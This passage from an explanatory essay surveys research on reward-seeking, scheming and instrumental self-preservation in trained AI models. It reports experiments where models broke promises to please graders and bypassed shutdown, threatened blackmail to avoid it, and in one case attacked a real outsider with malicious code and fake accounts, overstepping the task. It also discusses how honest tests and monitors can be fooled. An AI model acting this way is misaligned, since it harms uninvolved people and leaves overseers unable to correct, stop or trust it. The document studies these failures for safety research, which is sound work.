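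Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included harmful advice and the opinion that AI should enslave humans.

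This supports step 4, because nothing in the examples mentioned enslaving anyone. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the results of training are alien or unpredictable. In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write such code, and a malicious programmer is a familiar type in human writing.

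OpenAI researchers investigated this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). Inside models with the same problem, they found patterns of activity that corresponded to unpleasant characters, and they could use one of these patterns to predict whether a model would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This supports Pope's claim that developers can correct their mistakes, which natural selection could never do on purpose. But the researchers knew about the problem because the models said terrible things in response to ordinary questions. It would be harder to detect an unwanted goal that had not yet affected a model's answers.

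## Whether trained models come to pursue reward itself

Reward-seeking means aiming at the training score rather than what developers meant it to measure. A model that writes working code because the user needs it is not seeking reward, even if the code scores highly. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, and evolution never made humans aim at it. A language model, however, learns about neural networks, graders and reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could teach it to aim at the score.

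Some models seem to represent their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples from Anthropic's reports on its own models. While Claude Opus 4.8 was in training, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward. This doesn't show that the model wanted reward, just as a student who knows how the examiners mark may care mostly about the subject.

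### What people who understood evolution might want

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith imagines natural selection continuing to act on humans who understand how it works. They might come to value fitness itself, value something closely correlated with it, or pursue fitness as a means to something else. For example, a sect that wanted its faith to rule the world in a thousand years might tell its members to have ten children each, because it expected only their descendants to carry on preaching. People with any of these three motives would have large families.

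Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it pursues its score as a means to power, for itself or for other AI systems. He considered a model somewhat more capable than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own training, that developers had trained on long and varied tasks using the basic methods of 2023. He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that such a model would be a schemer. His main worry is that a great many goals would give a model a reason to score well now and gain power later, while the other goals that lead to good scores are much more specific.

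This is another counting argument, and Carlsmith warns that it can mislead if training works against schemers. Training may well do so. A schemer has to keep working out how its current task serves its distant aim and whether to defect now, which takes time and could reduce its reward. Scoring well might not protect its goal either, because training continues to adjust the weights of high-scoring models.

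### Motives that earn the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, apply the logic of selection to what happens inside a network in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model's decisions as the combined effect of many "cognitive patterns", computations that make some actions more likely. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the model does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to high-scoring actions, so a pattern gains influence by causing behaviour that gets it reinforced, much as long legs spread among Darwin's wolves. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that anything in the network resembles a desire.

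They then draw the causes and effects of selection as a diagram. For a model that writes code, it runs roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and approval from a reward model → reward → influence after release → effects on the world

In this simple picture, three sorts of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. Fitness-seekers aim at influence after release, or at something shortly before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers aim at a later outcome that they need influence to bring about, such as a world full of paperclips. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, perhaps to pass tests and to please the reward model (a second network that scores answers), which together lead to the same actions. These match Carlsmith's three outcomes fairly well.

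The motivations developers want are often not among those that score highest in training. Suppose that 5 of 100 tests contain mistakes, so that only wrong code passes those 5. A model that does what the user asked passes 95, while a competent reward-seeker, schemer or kludge passes all 100. Training pushes towards any of these three, but their scores are equal and so don't determine which one it produces. The three behave differently only in other situations, such as an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful.

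| What the model wants | Faulty test in training | High reward for a harmful act | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers intend | Fails it | Refuses | Does what they intend |
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts | Uncertain, but may act as if still in training |
| Influence after release | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| A long-term goal | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Seeks power |
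| A bundle of narrow motives | Passes it | Depends on the bundle | Depends on the bundle |

Developers can expose a reward-seeker before release with an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model reward for misbehaving. But a well-meaning model and a competent schemer would both refuse the offer, so developers who keep discarding models that accept may end up with a schemer.

In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, a motive's success in training depends on how common it is at the start as well as how highly it scores, so the highest-scoring motive may not prevail. Suppose the intended motive has 99 per cent of the influence and reward-seeking has 1 per cent, and that each round of training multiplies their influence by their scores of 95 and 100. After 20 rounds, reward-seeking would still have less than 3 per cent, and it would take about 90 rounds to reach half. Real training is messier,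 and a model may never try a particular way of cheating, in which case training cannot reward it. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward. A schemer could also lose its original goal through disuse if it only ever had to pursue reward during training.

This dependence on the starting point is also a weakness of the behavioral selection model. If each change depends heavily on earlier ones, a single diagram cannot predict where training will end. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores "rich-get-richer" effects, in which early advantages grow. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges a more important omission, which is how a trained model's reflection can affect its motives. People sometimes give up an ambition after thinking about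 where it came from, and the diagram does not represent that kind of change.

### Setting the grader against everyone else

*From personas to intentions* recommends telling rival motives apart by intervening so that they lead to different actions. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what a model believed its grader wanted and measuring how much its behaviour changed to match.

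Telling the model in a prompt what graders preferred did not work well, because it could recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of computer-generated memos, news articles and other documents about an invented world where, for example, graders gave higher marks to code that used single quotation marks. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

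An early version of the experiment failed. The documents described the preference of just one party, and models guessed that other parties would agree. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, decided that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. After that, the team always set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The result is

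gap = logit(share using single marks, first copy) − logit(share using single marks, second copy)

where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The team used three choices of coding style, none of which has a right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method nearly always identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did not instil the new preference very firmly. That explanation is plausible,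 but it leaves the method less well tested on models that really do put users first.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more impressionable in general. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

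Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
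|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late version's 87 per cent rate of broken promises was about the same before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make it less honest. The striking change came when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise nearly every time, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished.

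The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of style, this training raised the average difference in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in general.

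### Other readings of the o3 results

The experiment cannot distinguish Carlsmith's first outcome from his third, because a model will follow the grader whether it pursues reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking.

Training might also have changed the model's beliefs more than its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to cheat might conclude that its developers wanted it to cheat. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for OpenAI's graders, and a model could reasonably decide that the score is better evidence of what the company wants than a memo about values. If so, the late version was trying to obey but misjudged whom to listen to. In one transcript that counts against this, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken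 promise as a failure, considered what the grader would accept, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how the model usually reasoned.

The extra training could also have had other effects, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after it. The models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task, and the tasks were mostly short. All the evidence of a rise comes from one training run of a 2025 model without safety training, so the figures do not measure how often a released model lies.

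vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. That training may not have made Olmo seek reward. But Højmark's team had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply mean the set-up was wrong.

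Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. We would expect this of reward-seekers, but an agent might also study a scorer because it has taken "get a high score" to be its instructions. The transcripts are also not fully reliable, since 7 per cent of those METR examined were spoofed. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, notes more generally that alarming behaviour can come from conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

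### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking did increase during o3's training, we would like to know what caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team checked it on several models and training procedures. The framework is similar to an equation from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970, which splits the change in a trait's average between generations into the effects of selection and imperfect inheritance.

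The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on a wider variety of environments (types of task together with their scoring) favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. With ten environments, a model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate habit that scores well there. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts at each. But in both cases the model can practise the strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do that" in all 10,000 attempts, so more variety favours that strategy over the narrow habits.

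*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, makes the same prediction more precise. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end if there is enough variety. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is almost a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

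Developers now train models in a wide variety of environments. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the current number at about a million and says that reinforcement learning now tends to use more computing power than pretraining. If the prediction that variety favours general strategies is right, the pressure towards them is much stronger than when most reinforcement learning consisted of a few kinds of task.

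Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works across many environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic is also useful in many environments without being reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked works nearly everywhere too, so varied training should favour it over narrow habits, just as it favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking scores better only where the scoring is wrong. If 5 per cent of environments have faulty tests, a reward-seeker has a small but steady advantage. If none do, the two strategies score equally well, and which one training produces depends on which was more common at the start and which is easier to learn.

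Good behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to another. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it added a small amount of reinforcement learning for traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare, and found evidence that such training can make models more beneficial across a wide range of uses. This is encouraging, but the late version of o3 also kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. To find out whether the model trained for these traits had become honest or had learned that graders reward honesty, researchers would have to make it believe that the grader rewards dishonesty and see whether it still told the truth.

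## Self-preservation, dominance and kindness in agents that did not evolve

Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. Bostrom and colleagues ask why evolution has not already made us that way. Evolution could probably have made the body produce a substance with the same effect, so inability is a poor explanation. More likely, extra compassion would have reduced fitness. A very gentle forager could not have made a believable threat of savage revenge. Such a person might also have spared a beaten enemy who came back and won the next fight, or fed people who would never return the favour.

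But those effects would also make the drug good for everybody else, so it meets the challenge through value discordance. This holds even if conditions have not changed since the Pleistocene, because an unusually kind forager could have been good for the band while leaving fewer children than its other members. The limits of human compassion are therefore no evidence that more of it would be harmful or hard to produce.

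The reasoning also applies to traits we have plenty of. Fear of death and a taste for dominance are common in animals because they helped animals breed, so their being common doesn't show that every capable mind needs them. Some people conclude that AI will lack our vices, and others that it will lack our virtues.

### The case against a machine's will to live

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting the psychology of ambitious male primates onto it. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in 2019 that evolution gave animals both intelligence and a drive to survive, but that engineers can build intelligence without that drive.

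An article on the website Human Progress applies this to what the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their future depends on us because we are more intelligent. We might end up in their position if machines became more intelligent than us. The article answers that humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection, which tends to favour animals that destroy their rivals when they can get away with it. Two equally intelligent machines, it argues, could have completely different aims, and one might want nothing and do nothing.

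Natural selection favors self-preservation, since a hen that did not fear foxes would have left few chicks. In many social species it also favors seeking dominance, because high rank brings food and mates. These drives are hard to breed out. Human Progress points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and struggle when distressed, after thousands of years of being bred for docility. Unlike farmers, engineers don't have to start with an animal that already has these drives, so they might be able to build a machine with no desire to avoid being switched off.

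An AI therefore need not want survival or rank for their own sake. It could still seek both for other reasons.

### Staying in operation as a means to something else

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with almost any aim, and Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

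1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation.
2. So agents with those goals will probably try to stay in operation.
3. So they will probably resist anyone who tries to shut them down.

Suppose an AI agent has a project that is worth 100 to it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 80, and disabling it 100. An agent that cares only about the project will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any large project. Staying in operation and gaining resources are therefore instrumental goals, which an agent can have whatever else it wants.

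Thorstad points out that the second step does not follow from the first, because an agent may have several goals. If our agent also dislikes interfering with its own off-switch, and that dislike counts for 30, disabling the switch is worth only 70, so the agent will leave it alone. But if the project were worth 1,000, the same dislike would be too weak to stop the agent, because disabling the switch would be worth 970 and leaving it alone only 800. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what else it cares about and how much.

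For the argument to apply, the agent also has to look far enough ahead to notice that someone might switch it off. Resisting has to be likely to work, because a failed attempt could lead its developers to retrain it. The agent also has to be hard to replace. A person who dies halfway through writing a book leaves it unfinished, but if another copy of a model can take over, switching one copy off barely delays the project. And an agent whose task needs one file and ten minutes has hardly any use for extra money. The argument is strongest for an agent with ambitious, open-ended goals that nobody else will pursue if it stops.

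Thorstad is mainly interested in whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. To bear on that question, the third step has to hold when carrying on would be catastrophic. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals. For example, an agent that wants a shop to do well would fail if there were no customers left.

### Attempts to prove it

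Before 2025, several researchers tried to replace this informal argument with theorems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published one in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have scored perfectly in training. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states, including some it can revisit as often as it likes. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of being off with the value of one of these revisitable states produces another, equally likely goal. Under the new goal, shutting down is a mistake, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. With one revisitable state, shutting down can therefore be best for at most about half of the possible goals, and with nine, for at most a tenth.

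This is another counting argument, and it assumes that training teaches an agent nothing about new situations. Thorstad compares this to finding somebody's albino snake unattended. You could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but the number of such options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away. Models also apply much of what they learn to new situations, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone.

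The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a different result in 2024. It concerns agents that meet some standard conditions of rational choice and don't care whether they have interfered with their off-switch, only about what happens afterwards. Such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the switch whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when he asks.

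A request to shut down is also evidence that the agent's plan may be bad. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of being a disaster worth minus 1,000. The expected utility is about 9, so it goes ahead. People then ask it to shut down, which they would do in 90 per cent of cases where the plan was a disaster but only 1 per cent of cases where it was good. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster is now about 8 per cent and the expected utility of carrying on is about minus 73, so an agent that wanted good results would stop.

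That works only if the agent and the people agree on what counts as a disaster. If the agent has goals that its developers did not intend, it may learn from their request only that they object to those goals. Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for human preferences would ignore the request. But he replies that the assumption of so little concern needs its own defence, because an agent that does not do everything we want could still heed urgent warnings of a catastrophe.

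Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train away the motive for self-preservation. In simple grid games, they taught agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer game, but to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they played. Such an agent has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad objects that it also gives up rewards. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent will choose the long game and get ten coins, while an indifferent one picks at random and averages 5.5. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how much agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

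### A fear learned from books

A language model could also resist shutdown by imitating people's resistance to death. Most of what humans have written about death treats it as something to avoid, and computers in films often object to being turned off. A network that predicts such text well must have learned these patterns, so it could act like a creature that fears death even though it did not evolve that fear. This weakens the comparison between a trained model and a machine that starts without an animal's drives.

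Later training may remove the habit of resisting shutdown. If the habit remains, it should look different from resistance as a means to a goal. A model that resists in order to finish its task has less reason to do so if another model will take over, whereas one acting out a familiar story might resist most when threatened with permanent erasure, even if nothing else is at stake.

### Do models resist shutdown?

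Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and answered more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

Those figures are less alarming than they seem, because the models had instructions to do the problems and no reason to think the shutdown mattered. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the user made it clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the user said that allowing the shutdown took priority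 over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained the request more clearly to three leading models. Telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen ended the resistance completely. So did telling them that the reason was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A creature that feared death, or a model imitating one, would surely have resisted harder after hearing this. In this experiment, at least, the models seem to have resisted because they were trying to finish a task under unclear instructions.

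One result fits that explanation less well. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that most models in Schlatter's study resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions read before the user's message. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt special weight, so putting the instruction there should have reduced resistance if the models had only been unsure which instruction took priority. *The Law of Stop* concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only one of the things a model takes into account.

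In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a model with access to a fictional company's emails could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* gives blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

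Imitation explains the blackmail better than unclear instructions do, since no reasonable reading of a model's job includes blackmail. A mailbox that contains a threat and a guilty secret resembles the start of a thriller, where blackmail is a predictable next step. The models may also have reasoned that they could do nothing for the company once they were shut down. Lynch and colleagues called another version of their experiment "extremely contrived". The blackmail rates show that these models could act this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

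All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Thorstad adds that the mathematics experiment was a single study of a harmless task. *The Law of Stop* describes a safeguard that does not depend on a model's motives. A model's output does nothing until another program acts on it, so programmers can build the off-switch into that program. This is less reassuring if the model is an agent that can change the program.

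### Where kindness came from

Kindness has the same sort of history as the fear of death, so anyone who expects AI to lack one for want of an evolutionary past should worry that it will lack the other. Biologists have two main explanations for how natural selection could favour helping others. William Hamilton gave the first in 1964. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

rb > c

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the expected number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the extent to which they share genes through recent common ancestors. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

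Suppose a ground squirrel sees a hawk. Calling out lowers its own expected number of offspring by 0.1 and raises that of each squirrel that hears the call by 0.3. If only a sister hears, the benefit weighted by relatedness (rb) is 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so calling spreads. If only a cousin hears, rb is about 0.04, and selection favours keeping quiet. With eight cousins nearby, the total is 0.3, and selection favours calling again.

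High relatedness doesn't guarantee kindness. Miles describes naked mole-rats, whose average relatedness within a colony is 0.81, the highest on record for a wild mammal. They cooperate closely, yet the queen usually attacks and kills females that challenge her for the right to breed, often her own sisters. Hamilton's rule can explain this too, because it weights a relative's lost offspring by relatedness. If killing a sister gains the queen ten offspring and prevents the sister from having ten, the loss counts as only 8.1, so selection favors the killing.

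The other explanation is reciprocity, which Robert Trivers developed in 1971. Two animals that meet repeatedly can both gain by taking turns to help. Suppose each act of help costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, and after every meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. If both always help, each can expect (b − c) ÷ (1 − w) in total. An animal that takes help without returning it gets b once, and then its partner stops. Helping is therefore better when

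wb > c

Suppose helping gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the helper. If the two have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again after each encounter, partners who help each other can expect 20 points each, while a cheat gets 3. If the chance is only 20 per cent, they can expect 2.5 each, so the cheat does better. Reciprocity also requires partners to recognise a cheat and be able to withhold something it wants.

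Neither rule gives an AI much reason to be kind to people. We are not its relatives, and a machine that no longer needed our help would lose nothing if we withheld it. But humans are also kind when neither rule gives them a reason. They tip waiters they will never see again and take in injured hedgehogs. Selection gave our ancestors feelings that usually helped them pass on their genes, and we act on those feelings whether or not they still do, just as we enjoy sweet food whether or not it is nutritious.

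Natural selection did not give everyone the same feelings. Bostrom and colleagues mention a suggestion that sociopathy persisted because exploiting others works well when few people do it. A single cheat in a group of a hundred trusting people has plenty of victims, but as cheats become more common, they meet fewer trusting people. So selection may have kept kindness common without making it universal.

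### Is human kindness a fluke?

Some people hope that, if caring about others helped our ancestors succeed among other agents, an AI that learns among people may come to care about them too. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) gives four reasons to doubt this.

Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily inspect, might work just as well. Our kindness also depends on particular settings, such as how long our patience lasts and what we count as cheating, and a mind with other settings might not be kind in any sense we would recognise. Empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. If we use the same machinery to think about our own pain and other people's, imagining someone else's pain can hurt us. But an AI may model humans quite differently from the way it models itself.

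His last reason is that an AI might abandon kindness after examining its own motives. Suppose it notices that it helps people it can see and ignores those it can't, as many humans do. A human philosopher might conclude that distance doesn't matter and care about everyone, but the AI might resolve the inconsistency by keeping only the cooperation that benefits it.

One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* suggested changing "unnatural" to "contingent", since kindness has appeared often and reliably in nature. Another agreed that rerunning evolution would be a terrible way to get a kind AI, but thought it unnecessary because the ancestral environment affected us only through the brains we now have, which engineers could study directly. Steven Byrnes, who works on this, hopes to learn how our social instincts operate and then adapt them. He doesn't want to copy them exactly, partly because they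 may depend on having a human body and growing up in a family. The commenter who proposed studying brains also answered the worry about self-examination, arguing that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid changes it could see would destroy its altruism.

Language models are a further problem for Soares's second reason. The particular settings of human kindness appear throughout human writing, including novels, letters to advice columns and arguments about who should have apologised. A model that predicts such text well has learned a great deal about these settings, such as how long patience should last. Developers then train it to behave like a considerate character. OpenAI's researchers found harmful characters inside misbehaving models, which suggests that training can change a model's character. This does much less to answer Soares's other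 doubts, because an agent can know what a kind person would do and not care, and few models have yet had much opportunity to revise their own values.

Miles is far more pessimistic. He argues that more than a billion species have existed and only humans have escaped what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "a world without compassion". He concludes that developers who imitate biology are a billion times more likely to build an AI without compassion than one with it. He doesn't count dogs as an exception, because he thinks breeding has only masked their nature. Human Progress instead cites dogs as evidence that whoever controls an animal's breeding can make it friendly.

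The billion-to-one figure is not a probability, because species inherit most of their traits from common ancestors and so are nowhere near a billion independent trials. De Waal himself also described chimpanzees consoling the losers of fights. By the same reasoning, the odds against a machine that wrote essays or proved theorems were a billion to one, since only one species does either. Models do both because they learned from humans, and they learned about compassion from humans too.

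Miles adds that imitating the products of evolution is different from imitating evolution itself, and that he doesn't trust technologists to respect the difference. His warning is more plausible for AI systems that compete to survive than for a model that people train to be helpful.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, makes a more modest claim on the optimistic side. He thinks it fairly plausible that AI will be at least slightly kind to us, much as people are to animals. Even slight kindness could matter a great deal if sparing us took few resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI civilisation that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us ours. Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not necessarily give something up just because the loss was small, and that billionaires do not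 hand out a billionth of their wealth to everyone who asks. That is a fair reply to an argument based only on how little the AI would lose, but Christiano also gives a reason to expect some kindness. The comparison with animals is not very comforting, however, since people keep billions of chickens in cages as well as running wildlife reserves.

### A model that knew better

An incident at UK AISI in the summer of 2026 allowed researchers to test whether a model holds back when it understands that an action would hurt somebody. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what models were capable of. Internet access is no longer standard in its security tests.

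Mythos 5 looked for a way in through the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project owner uninvolved in the test, and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

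Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated "persona". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether that mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited its summary of its work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the owner was a real outsider. Then they either let it continue, with a program faking the internet's responses, or asked it about the situation.

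With about four edits, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than facts that led the model, when asked, to conclude that it should stop.

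Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the owner was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

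Mythos 5 was also good at finding excuses to conclude that the project's owner was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the owner was a planted character, although plenty of real programmers use such assistants. Elsewhere it argued that the owner could not be a stranger, because no proper exercise would send it to attack one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all favouring the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

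They then gave eight models 100 other simulated security challenges, to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
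| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect record in the table, but mostly because it didn't think the attack would work. Opus 5.5 has the same record and gave better reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, which may have made them more careful. In an assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suggests that changes to training may be responsible. GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because it said in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, and attacking somebody you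 believe to be imaginary is weaker evidence of malice.

The replays of the incident also start at an unusual point, when the model had nearly finished preparing its attack, and people in that position don't always stop either. The researchers could study the models' reasoning only through what the models wrote, which may not show what caused their behavior.

Even so, the answer to the question about Mythos 5 is clearly no, at least for long and frustrating tasks in computer security. Its judgement was fairly good when asked for, but had little effect on what it did while working. In 2022, Soares imagined a similar case, an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but not when it is reasoning about something else.

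### Which traits depend on training

An AI has no evolutionary past, so there is no reason to expect it to fear death, enjoy outranking its rivals or favour its relatives unless its training taught it to. Human writing might have taught it these traits, which is why the experiments on shutdown are worth repeating with each new generation of models. If AI systems came to compete with each other for survival, that could be another reason to expect these traits.

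Any agent, evolved or not, has instrumental reasons to stay in operation if its goals reach far enough into the future and it has too little concern for whatever stands in the way. Training determines whether a model is such an agent, and the result may not be what developers intended, especially if they reward finished tasks and rarely check how the model finished them.

Mythos 5 shows that an AI can be dangerous without animal drives. It would have attacked a stranger, apparently to finish an exercise, and nothing in the institute's analysis suggests that it was trying to survive or dominate anyone.

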